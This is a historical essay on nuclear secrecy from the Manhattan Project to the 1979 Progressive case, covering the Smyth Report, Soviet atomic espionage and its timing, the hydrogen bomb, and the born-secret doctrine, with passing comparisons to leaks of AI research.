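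Campbell reportedly persuaded the Army to let him keep printing atomic stories by arguing that their sudden disappearance from *Astounding* would alert the enemy. This account comes from *Scientifictionist* (1946), a fan magazine, and may be Campbell's own version. But the argument was sound, as Flerov's inference from the missing physics papers had shown.

### The "best-kept secret of the war"

On 9 August 1945 the *New York Times* reported that the censorship director had called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts that phrase with Wellerstein's research. The Army also promoted the idea that the secret had been well kept, and for Germany and Japan this was largely true. German physicists in British custody appeared genuinely surprised by the news of Hiroshima, and some suspected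 propaganda. There are hints that some German and Japanese scientists had suspected American work on fission, but neither country seems to have known how far it had gone.

Secrecy was only one reason for this ignorance. Wellerstein notes that German and Japanese leaders did not think anyone could make a bomb during the war, so they were not looking for one. The project's security was therefore never tested by a serious Axis search for an American bomb.

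The Soviet Union spied on the project and learned a great deal. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011) point out in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* that Moscow was well informed even about the first atomic test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, which the Americans kept secret from the public. President Roosevelt had not told his vice-president, Harry Truman, about the project, so Stalin knew of the bomb before Truman did.

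Other people worked out part of the secret without spies. A group of physicists in India inferred that a bomb project existed. Shortly before the bomb was used, the Army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret among politicians and journalists in Washington. The wider American public did not know about it, although Santa Fe residents might have known that a laboratory existed, and workers at Oak Ridge could see the factories.

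The public learned of the project almost three years after Groves's appointment in September 1942 and nearly six years after the government set up its first uranium committee in October 1939, but only 21 days after the first test. The last interval was short because the government decided to use the bomb, and nobody could destroy a city with a new weapon and keep its existence secret for long.

### The Smyth Report

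The US government planned its technical disclosure well before Hiroshima. In April 1944 Groves formally asked Smyth, a Princeton physicist, to write a public account of the project. By separating permitted subjects from forbidden ones, the report would also let the government prosecute anyone who disclosed the latter. In his foreword, Groves warned of severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

Groves also insisted that Smyth name the people who deserved credit, because he thought this would make security breaches less likely. Breit had acted on a similar idea when he promised physicists that they would keep credit for withheld papers.

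Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, wrote criteria for what they could release. Information had to help readers understand the project or be of real scientific interest. It also had to be harmless, already known to competent scientists or easy for them to work out. One test was whether a team of up to 15 people, no more than five of them senior scientists, could discover the information within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

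The published report covered the basic physics, the separation of uranium and the production of plutonium in reactors. Smyth left out implosion, the method used to detonate the plutonium bomb, as well as other weapon design work, most of the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Groves cared more about protecting these details than about hiding the overall picture, since he expected newspapers to work out which methods had succeeded.

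James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was alarmed when he first read the manuscript of the Smyth Report. Groves and James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, persuaded him that a report might be necessary to protect the most important facts. Truman approved its release on 9 August, and newspapers could publish it on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

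The Army's first printing of the Smyth Report, about 1,000 copies, included a sentence saying that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had very nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from working. Some fission products absorb neutrons and can interrupt the chain reaction. Groves had considered the information a borderline case, and the sentence was missing from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September.

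Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version included the missing sentence. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed this in 1948 and concluded that at least one Soviet specialist had studied the report very closely. According to Ord, the Soviets compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the difference alerted them to the importance of poisoning. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in a Shepherd Express review of his book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, says more generally that knowing a fact is forbidden can be as useful as knowing the fact. Anyone with the first edition already had the sentence, but its removal showed which statement about reactors the Americans wanted to take back.

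### Did the report help the Soviet Union?

In the same review, Gordin presents the critics' case that the United States published enough to give a highly organised state a general blueprint, though not enough to build a bomb. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called the report "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Dwight Eisenhower complained in 1952, shortly before he became president, that it had even given the exact locations of the production plants.

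Bertrand Goldschmidt, who worked on French nuclear weapons, explained that a general account could save a new programme a great deal of work by showing which of several expensive methods can succeed. This was a weakness in Groves's policy of protecting details, because a state that knew the right methods could work out many of the details for itself. Goldschmidt still thought publication was wise on balance because, like Chadwick, he expected complete silence to create a demand for information and lead to worse leaks.

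Ord thinks the Smyth Report would have helped many countries but was of relatively little use to the Soviet Union, whose spies had already supplied much of the same information. It was mainly useful to the Soviets for confirming intelligence that was sometimes unreliable. The bombing of Hiroshima had also proved that a bomb was feasible, which Ord considers one of the most important secrets. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after the bombing.

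Soviet officials still translated the report quickly. They had it typeset by mid-November 1945, published about 30,000 copies in January 1946 and distributed it widely to the scientists and engineers on their own project, who consulted it when they ran into certain obstacles. Ord's argument applies best to the few people who had seen the intelligence reports. Most Soviet engineers probably had not, and for them the Smyth Report may have been the first reliable overview of what they were trying to build.

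## Soviet atomic espionage: what was passed, when, and what it was worth

Soviet intelligence had been receiving secret material on the atomic bomb for almost four years when the Smyth Report came out in August 1945. The first material came from Britain, a year before Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, and the most detailed came from inside Los Alamos. Historians can date many of the deliveries and so calculate a rival lag for separate pieces of knowledge as well as for the whole programme.

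### What Moscow received

In July 1941 a British government committee codenamed MAUD reported that an atomic bomb was feasible. By September Soviet intelligence had a summary of the report. The likely source was John Cairncross, who later passed Tunny decrypts from Bletchley Park to the Soviets. In 1941 he was private secretary to Lord Hankey, who had access to the discussions of the report. The New York Review of Books, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, quotes his view that the source was "almost certainly" Cairncross.

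Cairncross denied being the source in 1993, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995). But Donald Maclean, another Soviet spy recruited at Cambridge, sent word of a possible bomb at around the same time, so Moscow knew by the autumn of 1941 regardless of who told it first. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American programme, had filed away his copy of the report without showing it to American scientists, and Ord thinks Moscow may have had its summary slightly before they saw the report. The report estimated that a plant making ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

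In March 1943 Moscow learned that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium, and that a reactor would produce plutonium, which could be used in a bomb. Soviet physicists had given up on natural-uranium reactors, but knowing that others thought them possible was enough to make them think again, and they almost immediately found an efficient arrangement by themselves.

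The information on implosion came from three men at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled the Nazis and joined the British programme, arrived there in August 1944 and worked in the Theoretical Division. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 18 when the laboratory hired him. David Greenglass was an Army machinist. The dates in the table are Ord's, except for the date of Hall's first contact, which also draws on the Department of Energy's account.

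| What Moscow learned | Kind of knowledge | When, and from whom | Counted from | Rival lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British scientists thought a bomb feasible | Feasibility | September 1941, probably Cairncross | MAUD report, July 1941 | about 2 months |
| The United States and Britain were working on a bomb | Existence | Early 1942, several sources | First US uranium committee, October 1939 | a little over 2 years |
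| Reactors could run on natural uranium | Feasibility | March 1943, perhaps Fuchs | Efficient layout proposed, July 1939 | 3 years 8 months |
| Reactors make plutonium, which works in a bomb | Choice of method | March 1943, perhaps Fuchs | Theory, May 1940 | 2 years 10 months |
| Implosion was under study | Choice of method | October or November 1944, Hall | Start of research, summer 1943 | about 16 months |
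| How the plutonium bomb was built | Detailed content | September and October 1945, Greenglass and Fuchs | First test, July 1945 | 2 to 3 months at most |

The last figure is a maximum because the Soviets had received some of the content earlier. Fuchs described the device to them before the first test and told them when and where the test would take place. The rival lag for much of the design was therefore negative if counted from the first working bomb. The lag for the project's existence was also negative if counted from Groves's appointment in September 1942, because Moscow had known of American work for months by then.

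### Ord's range of two months to two years

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the British and American programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, and he applies that range to AI. He does not show the calculation beside the estimate, but his dates suggest that the two-month figure comes from the MAUD report. The two-year figure probably comes from plutonium, which American scientists isolated in early 1941 and whose value Moscow learned of in March 1943.

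The upper figure counts from the isolation of plutonium. May 1940, when Louis Turner held back his paper, seems a better starting date, because American physicists already had the idea by then and the idea is what leaked in 1943. Starting there adds ten months. The reactor layout took even longer to have any effect in Moscow, but part of that interval passed before there was a firm result to steal, since Fermi and Szilard were not sure in 1939 that the layout would work. A range of two months to about three years fits Ord's own evidence better.

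Ord's dates for implosion also conflict. In one list, Hall hands over a detailed description of the bomb in October 1944, but in another, Moscow learns only in March 1945, from an unnamed source, that implosion could be useful. Hall visited a Soviet trading company in New York around his nineteenth birthday in October 1944, and soon afterwards gave an agent a report on the laboratory, its scientists and the basic science of the bomb. That report was probably more general than the first list implies. Either date gives a lag of between one and two years, so the conflict does not change the range.

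Much of the variation in the delay comes from where the spies were. Cairncross was already working for Lord Hankey when the MAUD report arrived. The Americans had been studying plutonium for almost three years before Moscow was told about it, and Ord can only tentatively suggest who the source was. Once Fuchs was at Los Alamos, the delay for new results fell to months or disappeared. An average over the whole war hides these differences. It also covers only the secrets that are known to have leaked, and including any that never did would lengthen it.

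### Why they spied, and how they passed vetting

Most of the spies volunteered, and most acted from conviction. Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941. Hall said in 1998 that he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly of the bomb, which he feared could turn one nation into a menace. Greenglass later described himself as "young, stupid, and immature" but "a good Communist". According to Ord, Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money, and some informants were disgusted when offered payment even for their time.

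The Soviet Union was a wartime ally, so a spy could believe that he was not helping an enemy. The United States was openly sending it enormous quantities of goods and industrial information under the Lend-Lease programme. Soviet officers called the stolen material "Super Lend-Lease" and flew it out from the same airfield as the Lend-Lease goods. Moscow also made official requests for reactor materials, including a kilogram of purified uranium. Washington agreed, but deliberately sent impure uranium.

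Vetting failed for a different reason in each case. Fuchs came with the British mission, and the Americans relied on Britain to vouch for its members. According to slides from the Los Alamos National Laboratory (2020), Britain had interned him and then made him a British subject in 1942. Rudolf Peierls, another German refugee, had recruited Fuchs for the bomb programme because he needed theoretical physicists. Greenglass joined both the Young Communist League and the Army in 1943, and he lied to get his clearance. The Army wanted him for his training as a machinist.

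Security vetting failed more strikingly with George Koval, an American citizen whom the Soviets had recruited by 1939, while he was living in the Soviet Union. The Times of Israel's *How a Jewish Manhattan Project scientist quietly helped the Soviets* describes him as trained by the Red Army and holding full US security clearance. He worked as a radiation officer at Oak Ridge from 1944.

A stricter political test would probably have excluded Greenglass, a machinist. It would also have excluded many loyal scientists, because a good number of American physicists had belonged to the Communist Party before the war and few of them became spies. Scientists were scarcer than money on the Manhattan Project, and Groves could replace a machinist far more easily than a theoretical physicist. Excluding machinists would therefore have disrupted the project least, but it would also have protected the least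 information.

### What counter-intelligence caught and missed

American security officers stopped some Soviet espionage attempts. In February 1943 they discovered Soviet approaches to physicists at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, put the physicists under surveillance and had some of them drafted so that the Army could send them elsewhere. In early 1944 the FBI learned of suspects at the Chicago laboratory, which dismissed them at once.

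Officials usually removed suspects quietly instead of arresting them. Klehr and Haynes give three reasons why they did not arrest Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project chemist, and Arthur Adams, his Soviet controller. A trial would have publicised the project before anyone had used the bomb, it could have upset relations with a wartime ally, and much of the evidence came from break-ins and searches without warrants.

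The investigators mostly followed known Communists and Soviet officers, a method that could miss a volunteer who approached the Soviets on his own. In the summer of 1944 a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York and left a package of secret papers on the Manhattan Project. Soviet intelligence never found out who he was. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all worked at Los Alamos at the same time, but none of them knew that the other two were spies, so none could have named the others if arrested.

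The U.S. Department of Energy considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project, given the size of the existing Soviet network and the number of sympathisers. That seems right for the project as a whole, which employed too many people for security officers to keep out every sympathiser. It is less convincing for Greenglass or Koval, whose records contained clear warnings.

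### The invention of "Perseus"

Older accounts include another spy, "Perseus". In 1991 Vladimir Chikov, a KGB colonel who worked in public relations, described him as an American physicist who had been at Los Alamos long before Fuchs. Ord credits Perseus with passing summaries of 237 secret papers in the spring of 1943. An older Los Alamos National Laboratory web page lists him as a possible fourth spy there.

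Most historians who have examined the story now think that the KGB invented Perseus. He appears to combine parts of Hall's life with false details, perhaps to protect Hall, who was still alive in 1991, or to advertise the KGB's achievements. In a 1999 memoir, Jeremy Stone, the president of the Federation of American Scientists, pointed to the physicist Philip Morrison as Perseus. Morrison showed that the details did not fit him, and Stone accepted his denial.

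The wartime messages mention a real source codenamed Fogel, later Pers. In 2009 researchers working from notes on KGB archives identified him as Russell McNutt, a civil engineer who worked on the Oak Ridge plant. The Department of Energy's account still treats Fogel and Perseus as one unidentified man. Ord relies heavily on two books that Richard Rhodes published in 1986 and 1995, before much of this was known. If Perseus did not exist, someone else sent the 237 summaries. The date of the leak may still be right, but its source is unknown.

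### What the material was worth

In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, noted that his latest batch of intelligence material came to about 3,000 pages. After the war another Soviet source put the total at about 10,000 typewritten pages. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Kurchatov told a party official, Mikhail Pervukhin, that espionage let his scientists bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the work.

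Historians usually express the value of the espionage as time saved. The Department of Energy puts it at at least 12 to 18 months, and Ord reports a common range of one to two years. Carnegie Corporation reports Holloway's view as months or even years. These estimates all depend on how long the Soviet Union would have taken without spies, which nobody can check.

Rhodes's figure of two years is the easiest to examine because he explains it. He reasons that without spies the Soviets would have learned of the plutonium route in August 1945, after the Americans had used it, instead of in March 1943. But Germany and Britain each found the route without spies within about a year of the Americans, and the Soviets also had the published neptunium article, so they might well have found it before 1945.

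The Soviet Union also lacked the uranium to make early use of the idea. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes, and in 1943 the country had a couple of tonnes. The United States and Britain had a policy of controlling high-grade ore, which Maclean probably reported to Moscow in February 1945, and by the end of the war they controlled about 90 per cent of the world's supply. Soviet forces then found uranium in defeated Germany. Kurchatov thought this brought forward the start of the first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year, which is close to the lower estimates of the time saved by all the spying. Because the uranium shortage limited how much espionage could speed up the programme, two years looks more like an upper limit than a middle estimate of the time spying saved.

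Soviet leaders were also slow to act on what they had. Another review of Holloway's book, in The Independent, describes the spies' reports as a running commentary on the Manhattan Project that Moscow did not exploit. Holloway attributes this partly to Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, who suspected a Western trick to make the Soviet Union waste scarce resources. "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar," he told an intelligence adviser. The Soviet project had about 20 scientists in 1943 and began in earnest only after Hiroshima, almost four years after Moscow learned of the British work.

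Beria's suspicion helps explain why a second source was valuable. Hall's material was less detailed than Fuchs's, but Kurchatov probably compared the two. Because neither man knew about the other, agreement between their reports made it unlikely that either had made an error or invented something. The agreement could not rule out a deception that the Americans had planned for the whole laboratory, but the bombing of Hiroshima removed most of that doubt.

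In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb almost identical in design to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. Copying a working design reduced the risk that the first Soviet test would fail, and estimates of the time saved may understate this benefit. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

### How long the spies stayed hidden

The spies' identities usually stayed secret far longer than the information they passed. American code-breakers did the most to uncover them. In February 1943 the US Army began a programme, later called Venona, to read Soviet diplomatic messages. The Soviets encrypted these with one-time pads, which are pages of random numbers that the sender adds to the message and the receiver subtracts. The cipher is unbreakable if each page is used only once, but under the pressure of the German advance on Moscow, the Soviet manufacturer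 printed about 35,000 duplicate pages. When two messages used the same page, code-breakers could subtract one from the other, which cancelled the random numbers and left a combination of the two texts to untangle.

On 20 December 1946 Meredith Gardner read part of a message that revealed Soviet espionage in the Manhattan Project. Progress was slow. Code-breakers eventually read about half of the NKVD intelligence service messages they had from 1944 but less than 2 per cent of those from 1945, and most spies appeared only under codenames. The CIA's *The American Response to Soviet Espionage* includes a memo about Fuchs that Robert Lamphere of the FBI sent to Gardner on 26 September 1949.

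Fuchs confessed in January 1950. On 22 May Lamphere showed him photographs of a chemist named Harry Gold, and Fuchs identified Gold as his courier, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Gold led the FBI to Greenglass, who named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. The chain of confessions ended there because Rosenberg and his wife Ethel refused to cooperate. The government executed them in June 1953.

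| Spy | Began passing material | Public exposure | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | Late 1941 | Early 1950 | 8 years |
| Greenglass | After his recruitment in November 1944 | June 1950 | 5½ years |
| Hall | Autumn 1944 | July 1995 | 51 years |
| Koval | Probably 1945 | 2007 | 62 years |
| Oscar Seborer | During or just after the war | 2019 | over 70 years |

Hall's case shows why official knowledge and public knowledge could be decades apart. In January 1950, code-breakers identified him from a decrypted message. The FBI questioned him in March 1951, but he admitted nothing. The message was the only real evidence against him, and the government did not want to reveal Venona in court, so it dropped the matter. Hall went on to a career in biophysics. The public learned about him when the United States released the Venona messages in July 1995, four years before he died.

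Moscow already knew about the code-breaking. Bill Weisband, a Soviet agent in the Army's code-breaking service, reportedly told Moscow about the programme in 1945, before Gardner's first success, and the British intelligence officer Kim Philby, also a Soviet agent, learned of it officially in 1949. The public learned of Venona 52 years after it began, while Moscow learned of it after two or three. Secrecy still had some value because Moscow probably did not know which messages the Americans had read, but for much of that time it hid the programme from Americans more effectively than from the Soviet Union.

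Koval escaped to the Soviet Union in 1948, while the FBI was concentrating on the American Communist Party. After he died in 2006, Russia's defence ministry disclosed that Soviet engineers had used his specifications to make one component of their first bomb (Fortune, 2023). Seborer was an Army technician at Los Alamos. In 2019, declassified documents revealed that he was the fourth spy there, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. There may have been other spies, since historians are still not certain whom several codenames in the messages refer to.

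### The Soviet test of August 1949

The Soviet Union also tried to keep its own bomb secret, because the news would encourage the Americans to build more weapons. It tested its first on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan, and secrecy failed within days, as Burr (2009) describes in the introduction to a collection of declassified documents.

On 3 September technicians found radioactive traces on air filters carried by an American weather plane from Japan to Alaska. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alarms, all with natural causes, so the Air Force sent up more flights to collect samples. A private contractor called Tracerlab and scientists at Los Alamos analysed the debris independently. Britain sent up its own planes, and the US Navy examined rainwater. The debris showed that a plutonium bomb had recently exploded, and analysts used weather records to date the explosion to the last days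 of August.

On 9 September 1949 Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the director of the CIA, gave President Truman a cautious memo whose first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia (History News Network, *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 2019). Truman told the public on 23 September (Truman, *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 1949). Measured from the Soviet test, the rival lag was therefore 5 days to the first radioactive trace or 11 days to the memo to Truman. The public lag was 25 days.

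The delay could easily have been longer. The Americans had begun building the detection system only in 1947, and it was not operating routinely until the spring of 1949. Soviet leaders did not know it existed. A test a year earlier might have gone undetected, at least for a while.

American intelligence was much worse at predicting the Soviet bomb than at detecting it. Analysts had estimated that the first Soviet test would most probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The CIA's analysts repeated the 1953 date on 20 September 1949, the same day that Vannevar Bush and other scientific experts wrote to the Air Force about the evidence of an explosion. Gordin notes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that scientists, generals and politicians all failed to predict the date.

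Soviet security was tight enough to keep foreign agents out, but some local people knew about the bomb project. When the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov got lost on his first visit to the Moscow laboratory, a local child told him it was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb". CIA officers did learn that a factory in the Soviet zone of Germany was producing purified calcium, which is used in making uranium metal, but the office that wrote the forecasts did not take this into account.

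The forecasters also did not know how much the Soviets had stolen, because compartmentalisation inside the American government kept evidence of Soviet progress from them. At a congressional hearing on 17 October 1949, Senator Edwin Johnson asked how Moscow could have found the best method without help. Hillenkoetter pointed to the skill of Soviet scientists. Lamphere had written his memo about Fuchs three weeks earlier. In February 1950, after Fuchs had confessed, an official, W. K. Benson, protested that the atomic intelligence committee had not received useful counter-espionage information.

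Knowing about the spying would have corrected only part of the error in the analysts' forecast. If espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, it would otherwise have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two or three years before the date the analysts considered most probable. The analysts had also underestimated Soviet science and industry.

Truman did not reveal the date of the test or how the Americans had detected it. The Soviet government would not confirm that it had tested a weapon, and tried to suggest that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. Soviet spies at the British Embassy later found out how the detection had worked. The public had no authoritative history until 1995, when two anthropologists, Charles Ziegler and David Jacobson, published one assembled from declassified records.

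## The hydrogen bomb secret, 1951–1979

The Soviet test of August 1949 prompted American officials to consider a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which fuses light atomic nuclei as well as splitting heavy ones. The existence of this work was secret until 1 November 1949, when Senator Edwin Johnson, who had questioned the CIA director about the Soviet bomb two weeks earlier, talked about it on television. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would go ahead with the weapon.

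The public knew of the hydrogen bomb programme a year before there was a workable design to keep secret. In March 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported that the scheme then under study would not work, and he and the physicist Edward Teller did not find a principle that worked until early 1951. That principle stayed classified until outsiders published it in the autumn of 1979, a technical lag of about 28½ years, or almost 27 counted from the first test.

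### How the other four powers got there

| Country | First hydrogen bomb test | Years after the US test | Years after its own first fission test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 November 1952 | – | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union (disputed) | 12 August 1953 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Soviet Union | 22 November 1955 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Britain | 8 November 1957 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| China | 17 June 1967 | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| France | 24 August 1968 | 15.8 | 8.5 |

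The Soviet date depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. On 8 August 1953 the Soviet prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, declared that the Americans no longer had a monopoly, and four days later came a test that newspapers reported as a hydrogen bomb. But the device got most of its energy from fission, and its designers could not scale it up as the Americans could theirs. American scientists knew this from the debris but could not correct the newspapers because the information was classified. The test of November 1955 was the first Soviet one to use the principle Ulam and Teller had found, so it is the better date for measuring how long the content secret held. The British date is also ambiguous, though less so, because Britain announced success in May 1957 after tests that had fallen well short of their target.

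Spies helped the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme less than they had helped build the first Soviet atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, and by early 1951 he was in a British prison. He had told Moscow about the earlier American ideas, and Soviet physicists pursued a version of them until 1954, which may have delayed them. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington. The FBI never found it, and nobody has shown that it reached the Soviet Union.

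Some American writers have argued that debris from the American test of 1952 could also have given the principle away, but Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, denied that his side had got anything useful from it. Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet bomb's designers, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague had collected fresh snow, hoping to find traces of debris, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. He also wrote that several Soviet physicists had reached the key idea at about the same time in 1954. Independent work seems the most likely explanation, although everyone who says so had an interest in who got the credit.

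British scientists also worked largely alone, because American law had stopped most exchanges with them in 1946. They studied debris from foreign tests, but it is hard to say how much they learned from it. China's Soviet advisers had left by 1960, and Chinese accounts credit the physicist Yu Min and his colleagues with finding the principle in 1965. There is little outside evidence to check this against.

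In France, Michel Carayol proposed the right idea in 1967, but his colleagues paid it little attention. According to French participants, a senior British weapons scientist, William Cook, then confirmed to a French diplomat that it was correct. France tested a hydrogen bomb less than a year later. The hint contained almost no technical detail, but the French learned from it which of their own ideas to pursue. Soviet physicists had similarly reconsidered their own ideas in 1943 because of news about Western reactors.

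China and France took almost equally long to develop a hydrogen bomb after the American test, but most of China's delay came from starting late. It needed less than three years to get from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. France had a fission bomb in 1960 but lacked the principle behind the hydrogen bomb for another seven years. France is the only one of the four cases in which secrecy about the design may have caused a long delay, though it also had other military priorities in those years.

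### The Nth Country Experiment

A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, so the secrecy of fission designs mattered too. Between 1964 and 1967 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tested how much protection that secrecy gave. For the Nth Country Experiment, named after whichever country might get the bomb next, it asked young physicists with recent doctorates and no knowledge of weapons to design a fission bomb from published sources alone. Two began the work, and a third later replaced one of them. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and experienced designers sent back the likely result.

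After about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory judged credible. By the mid-1960s, then, classification no longer stopped a small, competent group from designing a fission weapon on paper.

The experiment left out the harder part of making a bomb. The physicists did not have to obtain fissile material or build anything, and they could send questions to people who already knew the answers, whereas a real programme would have had to run the experiments. The physicists also knew that a bomb was possible and could read twenty years of open literature on nuclear physics, which made their task much easier than the one at Los Alamos.

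### Born secret

The law behind this secrecy, the Atomic Energy Act, dates from August 1946, when Congress transferred atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft would have let basic science circulate freely and restricted only "related technical information". According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), senators moved towards tighter control during the hearings, and news of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States in early 1946 strengthened their view. They dropped the distinction between basic science and technical information, and renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information". They admitted in their report that such protection would weaken day by day, since "the book of nature is open to careful, painstaking readers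 the world over".

The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided could safely be published. The born-secret doctrine comes from this definition. The phrase does not appear in the Act, but the Commission adopted the idea as a working assumption.

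Under the ordinary classification system, which is set by presidential order, information is open until an authorised official decides that it meets the criteria for secrecy. The order in force in 1979 also barred officials from classifying most private research unless the government had acquired rights in it. Quist explains that Restricted Data needs no such decision. Information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment it originates, and officials can only remove it from the category.

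The Act defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of its source. A private citizen who works out something about bomb design at home has therefore created Restricted Data, even if they have never seen a secret document. The Act does not forbid having the idea, but it forbids sharing it with people who lack clearance. In principle, the author might not be allowed to keep their own notes. This reach into private work distinguishes the doctrine from other secrecy law, and it is why people proposing to classify AI research have looked to it.

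Congress replaced the Act in 1954, mainly because companies wanted to build power reactors. The new law let private firms see some Restricted Data and allowed officials to declassify information if its release posed no "undue risk". Previously, they had to find that release would not harm security at all. Congress kept the born-secret principle and explicitly added weapon design to the definition of Restricted Data.

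For three decades the government rarely had to test the doctrine in court, because people complied. In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the later 1960s four companies studying a method of enriching uranium stopped when the Commission asked them to.

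### *The Progressive* and its article

*The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly published in Madison, Wisconsin, did not comply. In 1978 its editors commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. They thought the public deferred to experts on nuclear policy partly because the weapons seemed mysterious.

Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent about six months reading public sources, visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees, usually after telling them who he was and what he was writing. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the Commission's weapons work, permitted the visits. He had no security clearance and no access to secret documents, though somebody he interviewed may have accidentally revealed something secret.

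George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was among those who saw a draft. For years he had challenged his students to design a workable hydrogen bomb, and none had managed it. He urged the magazine not to publish, and when the editors refused he sent the draft to the Department. On 27 February 1979 the editors also sent the Department a copy and asked it to check the technical details.

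Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

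The government argued that this case differed from the Pentagon Papers case because Congress had passed a law allowing courts to stop disclosures of Restricted Data. It also argued that the Pentagon Papers were mostly history, whereas the article described a weapon then in service. It held that the information was "classified at birth", even though Morland had done the work himself, and that putting scattered facts together could produce something secret even if some of them were already public. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, swore that the concepts in Morland's draft were not in the public literature.

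The magazine's lawyers answered that the First Amendment allowed a prior restraint only to prevent direct, immediate and irreparable harm, and that the government was offering conjecture about what other countries might do. They argued that the Act prohibited "communicating" Restricted Data and did not mention publishing. If it did cover publishing, they said, it was too broad to be constitutional, because it banned everything on a subject, wherever the information came from, and gave citizens no fair way of knowing what they could say. They cited a wartime appeal court decision that a man who had compiled reports on American aircraft for Germany had not broken the espionage law, because all his material was lawfully available to anyone. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the government's Argonne laboratory, swore that a competent physicist could derive Morland's information from an encyclopedia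 article by Teller.

### The judge's balance

Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary order on 9 March and a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would fail and build a bomb sooner. Bertrand Goldschmidt had made much the same point about the Smyth Report.

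His decision rested on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the mistake. Wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Before issuing the injunction, he offered a panel of five mediators (two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge), but the two sides did not agree to it.

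The argument rests on a comparison of the worst outcomes, with little account of their probability. Such a test would justify almost any restriction on information about a sufficiently terrible weapon. The harm was also hard to call immediate, since a country with access to the article would still have needed years, a large industry and a fission bomb to build a hydrogen bomb.

Warren thought it significant that only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first test. This is weak evidence that the secret was protecting anyone, because those five were also the only countries with established fission arsenals that they had tested openly, and all of them had found the principle. He argued more convincingly that Morland had needed skill to recognise which public facts mattered. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion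 from a photograph in *Life* magazine. But foreign governments can employ people like Taylor, which suggests that they could have done Morland's work themselves.

### Why the case collapsed

The lawsuit revealed information. The Department's rules forbade its weapons experts to confirm or deny the accuracy of published articles. Yet the Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, stated in a public affidavit that Morland had correctly described the basic principles, and a government consultant swore that no other publication came as close to the real design. Until then, readers could not have distinguished Morland's account from any other amateur's guess. Removing a sentence from the Smyth Report had had a similar effect on a much smaller scale.

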